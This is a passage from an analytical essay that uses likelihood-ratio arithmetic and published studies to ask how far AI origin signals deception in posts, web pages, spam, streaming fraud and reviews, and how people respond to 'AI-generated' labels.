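Deceivers may well take up AI sooner than everyone else, because they need many posts and many invented people and don't risk a reputation for craftsmanship. Suppose that 90% of deceptive posts in the later period are AI-made, against 40% of honest ones. Deceptive posts are then 2.25 times as likely as honest ones to be AI-made, and an AI-made post has a 4.4% chance of being deceptive. That is more than twice the base rate, so AI origin is still some evidence of deception, but about 96 of every 100 AI-made posts are honest. Even if every deceptive post were AI-made, the ratio would rise only to 2.5, because 40% of honest posts are AI-made too.

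Cheap AI may also increase the amount of deception. Suppose 6% of posts were deceptive instead of 2%, and AI were used for 50% of deceptive posts and 40% of honest ones. An AI-made post would then have a 7.4% chance of being deceptive, compared with 5.1% for a post made without AI. Readers would have good reason to be more careful about all posts, but AI origin would be no more useful for deciding which ones to check.

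### A narrower class of posts

A reader sees a particular claim in a particular place, so the base rate that matters is the one for similar posts, not for the whole internet. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives a medical example, a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10. If 80% of 80-year-old men have the disease, a man of that age who tests positive has a 97% chance of having it. A 25-year-old with a prior chance of 0.5% has less than a 5% chance after the same result.

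With AI, the likelihood ratio can differ between classes too. Suppose that all 200 deceptive posts in the later feed are among 1,000 that claim to show a breaking event, such as a flood or a missile strike. Half of the 200 are AI-made, as before. Only eight of the 800 honest posts about the event are AI-made, because people who were there post what they filmed. The other 9,000 posts in the feed are all honest, and 3,912 of them are AI-made. The totals are the same as in the later period, so the ratio for the whole feed is still 1.25. But among posts about the event the ratio is 50, and an AI-made post has a 93% chance of being deceptive, compared with zero in the rest of the feed.

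This is a serious objection to any general claim that AI origin no longer matters, because AI origin can be a weak sign of deception on average and still a very strong one where deception does most harm. But the same arithmetic applies within the class, and the result there is just as sensitive to honest use. If the share of honest posters who used AI to sharpen shaky footage or illustrate events that nobody filmed rose from 1% to 10%, the ratio would fall from 50 to 5 and the chance of deception would fall to 56%.

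People who share a fake in good faith also count as honest users of AI-made content. Israel's foreign minister, for example, may have believed that the probably AI-made video he shared of the attack on Evin Prison was real. A reader who only wants to know whether the street is flooded cares less about motive. The relevant ratio for that reader is false posts to true ones, which would usually be higher than the ratio of deceptive posts to honest ones, since the neighbours' mistaken posts would count as false.

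A ratio measured in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which tests gave false alarms at a higher rate where the disease was more common, although textbooks treat a test's error rates as fixed. Only measurements in each field can settle whether AI origin is a strong sign of deception in breaking news and a weak one elsewhere.

### When a weak sign is worth acting on

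Even a weak sign can justify checking a post if missing a deception is bad enough. In the early period, the odds against deception were about 5 to 1 for AI-made posts and 54 to 1 for the rest. Checking an AI-made post therefore made sense if a missed deception was more than about 5 times as bad as a wasted check, and checking any other post made sense if it was more than about 54 times as bad. Someone who considered it 20 times as bad had reason to check only the AI-made posts. In the later period, the odds are 39 to 1 and 59 to 1, so the same person has reason to check neither kind, and someone who considers a missed deception 100 times as bad has reason to check both. AI origin changes the decision only for people who consider a missed deception between 39 and 59 times as bad as a wasted check.

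Weak signs have more effect when the question is already open. Zettl and Hecker (2026), in *Bayes at the Bedside*, give the example of a blood marker for multiple sclerosis with a ratio of 2.7, which raises a 30% chance of active disease to 54%. If a reader already thinks a post is 30% likely to be a hoax, learning that it is AI-made would raise that chance to 52% at AI origin's ceiling ratio of 2.5, but only to 35% at 1.25.

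Signs can also be combined. As *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* explains, the result after one test becomes the starting point for the next, so ratios multiply. Suppose an account's age and its copied profile text together have a ratio of 20. In the invented feed, they would raise the chance of deception from 2% to 29%, and AI origin would then raise it to 34%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group. If deceivers with new accounts are the same ones who use AI, AI origin adds less. Zettl and Hecker warn against simply assuming that several markers are independent.

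### When human origin becomes the better sign

Human origin may become a useful sign of honesty as AI origin becomes uninformative. If 80% of honest posts and 99% of deceptive ones were AI-made, AI origin would have a likelihood ratio of 1.24, about the same as in the later period. Human origin would appear on 20% of honest posts and 1% of deceptive ones, a ratio of 0.05, and only about one in a thousand human-made posts would be deceptive.

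A similar shift in video has worried philosophers. According to Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), people trusted recordings partly because faking them was slow and expensive. Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) explains the argument with Fallis's example of the venomous coral snake and the harmless king snakes that resemble it. The more king snakes there are, the weaker a sign of danger a striped skin is. Similarly, a video is weaker evidence of an event if someone could easily have made it without the event happening.

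*Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (Atencia-Linares, 2022) compares photographs and video with signals in nature and argues that deepfakes may make false positives more likely, but that the overall threat remains negligible. Biological signals do survive some mimicry, and Donath notes that a signal can stay informative as long as cheats don't overwhelm the population.

If video in general carries less information, proof that a particular video came from a camera becomes more valuable. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) argues that provenance records can raise confidence in verified content even if most content remains unverified. Mitrevska and colleagues likewise argue for labelling human-made content alongside AI content. Two conditions limit what these records and labels could show about deception.

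For human origin to be a strong sign of honesty, readers would need positive proof of it, because a missing AI label isn't proof. Deceivers would also have to have largely given up on real footage, as the 99% in the example assumes. In the later period, when half of deceptive posts are made without AI, human origin lowers the chance of deception only from 2% to 1.7%. Deceivers can keep putting new captions on old photographs, which is as easy as generating content with AI. Those captions would become more useful to them if readers started to trust certified camera footage more.

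## Where does machine origin still predict deception?

Most studies measure only one of the two shares needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Both can be worked out for music streaming, where machine origin is strong evidence of fraud. In other fields, a single share can still set an upper limit on the ratio, and in some fields that limit is too low for AI origin to matter much.

### Web pages and scientific papers

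Many people believe that machine-made text is making the web less accurate. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 303 American adults whether they were meeting false information more often as AI content spread, and 75% leaned towards yes. The published shares for yes, no and neutral add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong, but correcting any one of them would still leave a clear majority for yes.

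The same researchers then tested for the effect by sampling English pages from the Internet Archive for 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025, with at most one page from any site. They used Pangram to estimate how much of each month's sample was AI text. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims per page, and paid annotators searched for evidence and marked each claim as supported, refuted, lacking evidence or disputed. If AI text made the web less accurate, months with more of it should have had a larger share of refuted claims. The correlation was −0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the refuted share was, if anything, slightly lower in those months. If there were no link, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time (p = 0.27).

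The fact-checking was too small to settle whether AI-written pages contain more false claims, and it would probably have missed an error rate twice that of human-written pages. Fifty annotators with five articles each can cover at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight articles and at most about 38 claims a month. If 5% of claims on human-written pages and 10% of those on AI-written pages were false, the overall error rate would have risen from 5% to 6.75% as the AI share rose from zero to 35%. With 38 claims a month, the number of false claims would have risen from about 1.9 a month to 2.6, a change that ordinary month-to-month variation would hide.

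It also compared months, whereas the likelihood ratio depends on comparing pages. Dolezal and colleagues compared AI pages directly with other pages on properties other than accuracy, and found, for example, that the AI pages scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment. For accuracy, they reported only the monthly correlation. They also counted only refuted claims as errors, so a detail that a chatbot invents about an obscure company usually won't count, because an annotator will find no evidence either way.

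So the result is some evidence against a large increase in false content, but very little evidence about whether an AI-written page is more likely to be false than other pages. Given the 35% AI share, the ratio for a new site can't be much above 3 if most new sites are honest.

The limit is even lower for scientific papers. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) estimated from changes in word frequencies that 89% of the papers in PubMed Central, a large free archive, involved a language model by the end of 2025. Even if every fraudulent author used one, the ratio would be only about 1.1, so editors would learn almost nothing about fabrication from finding traces of a chatbot. A machine-written Methods paragraph could be a somewhat stronger sign, with a limit of about 3, because authors used language models for only about 32% of paragraphs in Methods sections,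 compared with 68% in Discussion sections.

### Misleading posts on X

Researchers know much more about AI's share of misleading posts than about its share of honest ones. On X, users can write a Community Note, a short correction that appears under a post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers 82,076 posts flagged as misleading in such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. A language model identified 6,024 of these posts, or 7.3%, whose notes mentioned AI generation.

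The sample contains no honest posts, so the 7.3% estimates only the top half of the ratio. It is compatible with all three of the following cases. If 1% of honest posts on X were AI-made, AI origin would be about seven times as common among misleading posts as among honest ones. If 7.3% were, AI origin would be useless as a sign of deception. If 15% were, and misleading posts were rare on the site, an AI-made post would be about half as likely to be misleading as the average post.

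The number is also flawed as a numerator. Note writers can mention AI only when they notice it, so a convincing fake with a note about some other error counts as human-made. They may also write notes on harmless pictures just because AI made them, which raises the number. Jokes and honest mistakes get notes too, so a misleading post isn't necessarily a deceptive one. About 19% of the AI-made posts were entertainment, compared with 10% of the others, and a language model rated 77% of the AI-made posts hard to believe, compared with 62% of the others.

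AI-made misleading posts got on average 40% more views than other misleading posts, and about 12% more after Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for topic, media and account size. Given the raw gap, AI-made posts drew about 10% of all views of misleading posts. This extra reach makes the fakes matter more, but it doesn't make AI origin a better sign of deception, because harmless AI pictures may also spread further than ordinary ones.

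*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses CONVEX, a newer dataset that covers only images and videos and runs to January 2026. AI-made content was the subject of 16.3% of its roughly 66,000 notes on images and 12.8% of its roughly 86,000 notes on videos. In the earlier study by Drolsbach and colleagues, the AI share of posts with an image or video works out at about 9%. The rise is probably real, since the number of AI-made images in CONVEX grew from 1,524 in 2023 to 5,520 in 2025, but the datasets also differ in which notes they include. Drolsbach and colleagues kept only posts whose notes had won agreement, while CONVEX also includes notes still waiting for ratings. In CONVEX, 36% of AI-made videos got a note that reached a verdict, compared with 30% of real videos with false captions, so counting only agreed notes will tend to overstate AI's share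 of video.

Real media with a false caption was the largest category, making up 60% of the image notes and 76% of the video notes. Someone who suspected only AI-made videos would have missed about seven in eight of the videos in this collection.

Software can't yet reliably measure what share of honest pictures on X are AI-made. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detection systems on about 21,700 images from the same notes. The most accurate, a general-purpose OpenAI model, caught 55% of the AI-made images and wrongly flagged 15% of the real ones. If 5% of the honest pictures on X were AI-made, it would flag about 17% of them. Every system also caught fewer AI images in late 2025 than in early 2023. For text, the Pangram browsing data that 404 Media reported cover ordinary posts on X, but most of the AI-made posts with notes were labeled AI-made because of a picture or a video.

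The nearest thing to an ordinary rate for AI-made visual content comes from *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, an AI Forensics audit by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025). It checked the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. A quarter of the TikTok results were AI content, but the audit found only 13 such posts on Instagram. Dividing X's 13% for video by TikTok's 25% gives a ratio of about a half, which would make AI origin a mildly reassuring sign. That ratio is unreliable because the platforms differ and some of the TikTok videos were themselves misleading. The comparison still shows that AI-made posts may be no more likely than others to be fake, even where a growing share of fakes are AI-made.

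### Fact checks and election deepfakes

Professional fact-checkers now encounter AI more often than these notes suggest. ImageWhisperer's *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) gathered 2,189 claims that 41 organisations had checked in early 2026, and classed 683 of them, or 31%, as involving AI. The claims came from searches of a Google database with terms that included "deepfake", so the sample probably overrepresents AI. A language model sorted the claims, and some of the categories counted as AI, such as fabricated screenshots, needn't involve it. Old or out-of-context pictures and footage still accounted for 616 claims, compared with 503 for AI images, AI videos and deepfakes combined.

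That gap used to be much wider. AMMeBa, a 2024 survey of fact-checked images led by Google researchers, found hardly any AI-made images before the spring of 2023 and a steep rise afterward. Pictures in a false context were the most common kind of visual misinformation then, too. Like the later counts, AMMeBa largely leaves out pictures that mislead nobody, because fact-checkers rarely write about them.

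The Community Notes studies show how often misleading content was AI-made, but not how often AI-made content was deceptive. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University addressed the second question in December 2024, when they reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, collected by the magazine *Wired*. They judged that 39 had no deceptive intent, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

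The review's sample consists of cases that reporters thought worth recording, which would leave out routine uses such as a campaign tidying its newsletter with a chatbot. The deceptive share of all AI-made campaign content must therefore be lower than the half found in the review. It is probably far lower, given that the study of American candidates in 2023 to 2025 found AI text in 7.6% of their samples. If 2% of all election content were deceptive, a deceptive share of half would imply a ratio of 49, but the ratio for all AI-made campaign content would be lower. The review is better read as a finding about notorious cases, and even among those, half weren't meant to fool anyone.

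### Streaming music

The music streaming service Deezer (2026) reports that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with 8% of all streams on the service. A fraudulent stream is a fake play, usually by software, meant to collect royalties.

The ratio is the odds after seeing a sign divided by the odds before. The odds that a stream of an AI track was fraudulent were 85 to 15, or about 5.7. For streams overall, they were 8 to 92, or about 0.087, so the ratio is about 65.

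That ratio is a peak, because the 85% comes from the worst month while the 8% covers the whole year. If half of AI streams were fraudulent in a more typical month, the ratio would be about 11, which is still strong. Deezer's position may also raise the ratio. The company has removed AI tracks from its recommendations, so fewer real people come across them and fake plays make up more of the remaining streams. A service that recommended AI tracks freely would probably find a lower ratio. Deezer also sells its detection tool, so it has a commercial interest in the link between AI music and fraud. If its fraud checks count AI origin against a track, the figure is also partly circular.

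Even so, most fraudulent streams on Deezer are fake plays of tracks that aren't AI-made. AI tracks receive between 1% and 3% of all streams, and 85% of those are fraudulent. Of every 100 streams, 8 are fraudulent. If AI tracks receive 3% of streams, they account for 2.55 of those 8, or about a third. If they receive 1%, they account for about a tenth. AI origin is a good reason for Deezer to look closely at a track's plays, but checking only AI tracks would miss most of the fraud.

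Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so each fraudulent payment leaves less for everybody else, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. An unknown song with a million fake plays stands out. A fraudster attracts less attention by spreading those plays across a thousand songs, which a music generator can supply in an afternoon. Deezer was receiving about 20,000 AI tracks a day in April 2025 and about 60,000 in January 2026. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. AI tracks still made up an estimated 1% to 3% of streams.

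The fraud deceives the royalty system, which counts bots as listeners, though the song may not deceive anyone. People who replay an AI track because they enjoy it are honest listeners, and they are no longer unusual. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a long playlist adds few streams, but if honest listening to AI tracks keeps growing, the ratio will fall. On Deezer's figures, AI tracks made up at most about 0.5% of honest streams in 2025. If that rose to 5% and fraudsters changed nothing, the ratio would drop from 65 to about 6.

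### Email

Spammers also benefit from volume, and they started using chatbots early. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI generated 51% of spam in April 2025, according to Columbia Engineering. They had checked their detectors against emails from before ChatGPT, and they consider the estimate conservative.

The other half of the ratio, the share of ordinary email written with AI, is missing because few people let researchers read their email. Exclaimer (2026), which sells email signature software, found that 65% of 1,000 American adults use AI for some of their communications, but that is a share of people, not of messages, and it includes those who use AI only once a month. Other business writing is a better substitute. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated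 that by late 2024 language models accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, about 18% in complaints to a financial regulator and just under 10% in small firms' job advertisements.

If ordinary email lies in that range, the ratio for spam is between about 2 and 5, which makes machine origin a weak sign of spam at best. It is an even weaker sign of deception, because a lot of spam is unsolicited advertising from sellers who are open about who they are.

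Business email compromise is deceptive by definition, since the scammer poses as a manager or a supplier and asks an employee to send money. The same research found AI text in only about 14% of these emails, which gives a ratio of about 0.6 to 1.4. On those figures, a finance clerk with an urgent payment request has little reason to consider whether a chatbot wrote it. One likely reason for the lower share is that these scams rely on a few short messages to chosen people, which take little effort to write by hand. Columbia Engineering quotes the lead researcher as saying that attackers mainly use AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes, and haven't changed their methods. Readers can therefore rely less on careless spelling to spot a scam.

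Security companies publish much higher numbers, but they disagree too widely for me to base a ratio on them. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report* found that AI-generated phishing made up between 1% and 4% of the threats users reported until it jumped to 56% in December 2025, then fell to 40% in January 2026. That swing looks more like a few big campaigns than a lasting change in how criminals work. KnowBe4 (2026), which sells security training, called 86% of phishing attacks AI-driven. With press releases as the honest content for comparison, these numbers would put the ratio anywhere from below 0.2 to 3.6.

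### Reviews and profile pictures

For product reviews, we don't know what share of fake reviews or what share of genuine ones are AI-written, although the total numbers of fake and AI-written reviews have been estimated. The Transparency Company, an American firm that looks for fake reviews, examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It considered nearly 14% of them likely to be fake and was confident that 2.3 million, about 3%, were at least partly AI-written. AI origin would be close to proof that a review was fake if all 2.3 million were among the fakes, and no evidence if AI use were equally common in fake and genuine reviews. Its actual value as evidence is presumably in between, because genuine customers also have reasons to use a chatbot, especially if they are writing in a second language.

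Machine-made profile pictures look like a more promising sign of deception. In a 2024 study, Yang, Singh and Menczer collected 1,420 accounts on Twitter, now X, whose profile pictures were faces from an early type of image generator. They found these accounts spreading scams and spam and amplifying coordinated messages. From a random sample of active accounts, they estimated that at least 0.021% to 0.044% had such a face. Because these faces are so rare, they could in principle be thousands of times more common among deceptive accounts than among honest ones.

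Whether a generated face predicts deception depends on how many fake accounts use one, and the study by Yang and colleagues didn't measure that. Their method also relied on older generators putting the eyes in the same place in every picture, which newer generators don't do. The study looked at realistic faces belonging to nobody, but ordinary people now use the newer generators to make flattering portraits of themselves. Such portraits are much more common among honest users than the invented faces ever were.

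### Footage of wars and disasters

Machine origin should be the strongest sign of deception in realistic videos that claim to show a missile strike, because real witnesses can post what they filmed. None of the large datasets measures these videos separately, but they allow a rough estimate. If 13% of misleading strike videos were AI-made, the same as AI's share of all video notes in CONVEX, and 1% of honest strike videos were, AI-made videos would be 13 times as common among the misleading ones as among the honest ones. If only 0.1% of the honest ones were AI-made, they would be 130 times as common.

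Honest use may be less rare than that. Deepfakes made up 11% of what Rijsbosch and colleagues found with ordinary search terms. If most of those were honest, the limit on the ratio would be about 9. But they didn't sort the posts by intent, and one of their terms, "trump", brings up plenty of satire that a search for a missile strike wouldn't. Some people also use AI to sharpen real footage, and seven of the AI cases in ImageWhisperer's count were such enhancements.

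If a video of a strike is AI-made, it isn't a recording, so it is no longer a reason to believe the strike happened. The strike may still have happened, though. The attack on Evin Prison was real, but a video of it was probably AI-made. Learning that a video came from a camera is only a slight reason to trust it more. With 13% of misleading videos and 1% of honest ones AI-made, it multiplies the odds of deception by only 0.88, because most misleading videos come from cameras too.

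### What separates the strong fields from the weak

The table sets out which terms are known. The limits assume that most items in a field are honest.

| Field | AI share of deceptive or misleading items | AI share of honest items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer streams, 2025 | 11% to 32% | 0.2% to 0.5% | About 65 at the monthly peak |
| Spam, April 2025 | At least 51% | Unmeasured; 10% to 24% in other business writing | Roughly 2 to 5 |
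| Business email compromise, April 2025 | About 14% | As for spam | Roughly 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Videos with notes on X, to January 2026 | About 13% | Unmeasured | Unknown |
| New websites, mid-2025 | Unmeasured | About 35% | At most about 3 |
| Biomedical papers, end of 2025 | Unmeasured | About 89% | At most about 1.1 |

How well machine origin predicts deception depends mostly on how much reason honest people have to use AI for that kind of content. Scientists writing in a second language and firms that need a press release quickly have good reason to use a chatbot, but someone who witnessed a flood has little reason to generate an image or video of it.

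Deceivers use AI more when they make money from volume. Fake plays, spam and fake reviews all bring in a little money per item, so a tool that makes items almost free is worth a lot. Where one good lie is enough, as in business email compromise, AI saves less work and is less common. But honest people, and people who are merely tiresome, can also make money from volume. Stanusch and colleagues found that accounts specialising in automated AI content had posted more than 80% of the AI imagery in TikTok's search results. Many of those accounts want views, which they can get without lying. Volume by itself is therefore weak evidence of deception. Spammers use AI at least as heavily as streaming fraudsters do, but the ratio of AI use among deceivers to AI use among honest people is many times smaller in email, because honest writers use it too.

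The third difference is whether people treat the medium as evidence. Text has never been good evidence that its subject exists, because anyone could type a false sentence, and chatbots only make that easier. A recording of an explosion or a photograph of a face, however, has usually meant that there was an explosion or a person. Generating one gives deceivers false evidence that they couldn't create by writing, while honest people who can record the real thing gain nothing from generating it. Music doesn't fit this explanation, because people don't listen to songs as proof of anything. Its high ratio comes from volume and from how little honest listening AI tracks have had so far, though honest listening is already increasing.

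## What do people infer from an AI label?

People scrolling through a feed don't know how strongly AI use indicates that a particular post is deceptive, so they decide for themselves what an "AI-generated" label implies. Some may read it as a note about tools, like the name of a camera, and others as a warning that the post is untrue or its maker dishonest. Experiments suggest that most people know the label describes origin but still believe the post slightly less.

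### Which words sound like an accusation

In 2023, Epstein and colleagues asked more than 5,100 people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China what nine possible labels meant to them. Eastwood's *How should AI-generated content be labeled?* explains that each participant got one term, such as "AI generated", "deepfake" or "edited", read descriptions of 20 kinds of content, and decided whether the term applied to each. People linked "AI generated", "generated with an AI tool" and "AI manipulated" most closely to content made with AI. They linked "deepfake" and "manipulated" most closely to content that could mislead, whether or not AI had made it. "Synthetic", "edited" and "not real" matched neither kind of content well.

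Adding "AI" before "manipulated" led people to read the label as describing how content was made rather than whether it was deceptive. Translation can also change a label's meaning: Chinese speakers associated "artificial" with human involvement, while speakers of English, Spanish and Portuguese associated it with automation. TikTok (2023) said that research by David Rand of MIT, one of Epstein's co-authors, had helped guide the design of the "AI-generated" label it was about to test.

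So people can distinguish machine-made content from deceptive content when they have a description of it. In a feed, they see only the post and its label and have to guess the rest. They may suspect deception even if they know the label refers only to how the post was made.

How people feel about AI content also varies between countries. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, report from the same survey that Americans would feel negatively about someone who posted content labelled "AI-generated", though less so than if it were labelled "manipulated" or "not real". Mexicans and Brazilians said they would feel positively about someone who shared AI content. Most labelling experiments took place in the United States or Britain, so their results may not hold elsewhere.

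### Labels on misleading pictures

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading. Some saw the post unchanged, and others saw it with a label in a small banner under the image. Participants reported how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. After an unrelated task meant to distract them from the label, they rated how much they believed the post's claim.

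The first experiment used labels that platforms were already using. The second combined two kinds of wording, so a banner could mention AI, warn that the image "could mislead people", or do both. The changes in belief below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A fall of 0.14 would move someone from the 50th percentile to roughly the 44th, and a fall of 0.27 would move them to roughly the 39th.

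| Experiment | Label | Change in belief, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI-generated" | −0.14 |
| October 2023 | "False" | −0.23 |
| October 2023 | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| December 2023 | AI mentioned, no warning | About −0.23 |
| December 2023 | Warning, AI not mentioned | About −0.21 |
| December 2023 | AI mentioned, with warning | −0.34 |

Mentioning AI lowered belief by 0.18 on average, and the effect was about 0.10 weaker when the banner also carried the warning. These published figures imply a drop of about 0.23 without the warning and 0.13 with it.

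In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" had about half the effect of "manipulated", which fits what Epstein and colleagues found about the words. In the second, a plain statement about AI lowered belief as much as an explicit warning did. Participants in that experiment also rated the AI label 0.21 standard deviations higher than the warning for helping them understand whether the content was true or false. So at least some of them took a statement about how the picture was made as a judgment of whether it was true.

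The plain AI label hardly affected what people said they would do with the post. Intended sharing fell by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and either drop could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI all made people less willing to share the post, like it or look for more information. The labels may have differed because people share pictures that are funny or striking, and knowing that AI made a picture need not make it less so. The measure is weak, since people were predicting their own behaviour after seeing one post, and a few said they hadn't noticed the label at first.

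These pictures all made misleading claims, so people were right to believe them less. But any label that made people more doubtful would therefore have looked like a success.

A good label increases discernment, the gap between how much people believe true content and how much they believe false content. Suppose readers rate the believability of true posts at 60 out of 100 and false posts at 40, a gap of 20 points, and a label lowers the rating of false posts to 35. If the rating of true posts doesn't change, the gap widens to 25. If true posts also lose 5 points, the gap stays at 20 and readers have only become more suspicious. If true posts lose 10 points, the gap shrinks to 15 and readers have become worse at telling true from false. An experiment that shows people only false posts can't distinguish these cases, because the rating of false posts falls from 40 to 35 in all of them. Wittenberg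 and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for tests on content that isn't misleading, because platforms often label all the AI images they detect.

### Labels on true claims

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts that paired true and false claims with AI-made and human-made images. They wanted to see whether AI labels make people think about a claim or whether people simply rely on the label. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, as lawmakers hope. They also made people more hesitant about true claims illustrated with AI images, and affected how people judged posts with human-made images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues concluded that people relied on the labels too much.

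Some of that hesitation may be justified even when the claim is true, because a generated picture isn't evidence that the event happened. Experiments with text avoid most of this problem, since a headline isn't a recording of the event.

Altay and Gilardi ran two such experiments. In the first, in late summer 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans each saw 16 news headlines, half of them true. Each story had a human-written headline and a ChatGPT one, and each participant saw only one of the two. Some participants saw no labels, some saw correct AI labels, and some saw AI labels on half the ChatGPT headlines and, wrongly, on half the human-written ones. Another group saw the label "false" on the false headlines and no AI labels.

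Labelling an AI-written headline as AI-generated lowered its accuracy rating by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label left the 1.32-point gap between their unlabelled ratings more or less unchanged. Mistakenly labelling human-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, averaged over accuracy and willingness to share, and the drop tended to be larger for true headlines. On average, the AI label lowered ratings by 2.66% of the scale, and the label "false" lowered them by 9.33%. The "false" label appeared only on false headlines, so it did help people tell true headlines from false ones.

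The AI label couldn't help readers tell whether a headline in this experiment was true, because half of the AI-written headlines were true, the same share as among the human-written ones. Its likelihood ratio was 1, and a reader who knew that would have ignored it. Participants didn't know. Those who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the newsrooms' originals, by 0.23 points, and the label removed nearly all of that advantage.

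### What readers think the machine did

Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find the reason. Before seeing any headlines, some participants read one of three definitions of "AI-generated". In the weakest, a journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI tidied the prose. In the middle one, AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources. In the strongest, AI picked the topic and wrote everything. Other participants saw the labels without a definition.

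Headlines labelled without a definition were rated about 0.10 points lower, and those with the strongest definition were rated lower by almost as much, 0.08 points. Labels with the weak or middle definition made no significant difference. When asked what "AI-generated" meant, participants most often said that AI had written the whole article. So readers who get no explanation seem to assume that no journalist worked on the story, and to rate it lower for that reason.

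This suspicion differs from the one the photographers feared in 2024. Readers seem to worry less that someone is deceiving them than that the story is false because nobody checked it, although the experiment measured only belief and sharing and didn't ask about motives. The worry is reasonable, because a chatbot working alone does make things up. Readers who assume full automation are also sometimes right, since Russell and colleagues found many newspaper articles written entirely by machine, though an editor may still have read them. But readers can't tell those articles from ones where AI only fixed the grammar, and the same label could appear on both.

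Two earlier experiments that Altay and Gilardi discuss found losses of a similar size. When Longoni and colleagues labelled human-written headlines as AI-generated, the headlines' perceived accuracy fell by 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points. When Toff and Simon labelled whole AI-written articles, trust in the articles fell by 3.6 points, though much less when readers could see a list of the AI's sources. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, however, cite an experiment by Li and Yang in which labelling accurate and inaccurate articles had no significant effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or sharing.

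These results could all be peculiar to people who volunteer for paid online surveys. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) surveyed 3,861 people in mid-2024 from a British panel recruited at random from a list of addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the range. It also slightly reduced people's interest in learning more about the policy, but didn't change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation.

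The experiment included no false article, so it can't measure discernment. Some participants read an article that argued only for basic income, under the headline "UBI: A Brighter Future for All in the UK", while others read a balanced one. The label hurt both articles about equally, which hints that it didn't make people read more closely. If it had, it should have hurt the one-sided article more.

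Familiarity with generative AI mattered more than the slant of the article. A random half of participants first read a few neutral sentences explaining what generative AI is and that news organisations were using it. This introduction made the label less damaging, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had expected. Their estimates imply that the label lowered scores by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the introduction and about 0.08 among those who had. At the time, about half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so some of the drop may have been a reaction to something unfamiliar.

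For text, the evidence supports a modest effect: AI labels lower readers' ratings of both true and false claims, mostly by 2% to 4% of the rating scale. This is much smaller than the effect of labeling something false, and far smaller than the difference readers already see between true and false headlines. People treat the AI label as a reason to be slightly less sure of what they read, not as a sign that it can't be trusted. The label therefore does little against deception and is slightly unfair to honest people whose work carries it.

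### Persuasion

A political message can persuade people who have doubts about its author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. They had an OpenAI model write arguments for four policies that few people had firm views about, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Participants gave their opinion before and after reading one message. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

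The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label made no significant difference, although nearly 95% of the people who saw it believed it. Messages with the AI label moved opinion an estimated 0.1 points more than messages with no label, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way, so the label is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Messages with the AI label moved opinion about 1 point less than messages with the human label, which was also within the range of chance. Only older participants responded differently, moving about 3 points less when they thought the author was an AI rather than a person.

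Gallegos and colleagues also found that the label had no effect on how accurate people thought the messages were, which conflicts with the headline experiments and the British one. The wording may explain the difference, because "expert AI model" also implies competence. The messages also cited evidence and expert opinion, so readers could assess more than the author. An argument for paying student athletes is just as sound if a machine wrote it, whereas a picture offered as evidence is weaker if a machine made it. Requiring propagandists to label their AI-written essays would probably make the essays only slightly less persuasive.

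### Trust in the person

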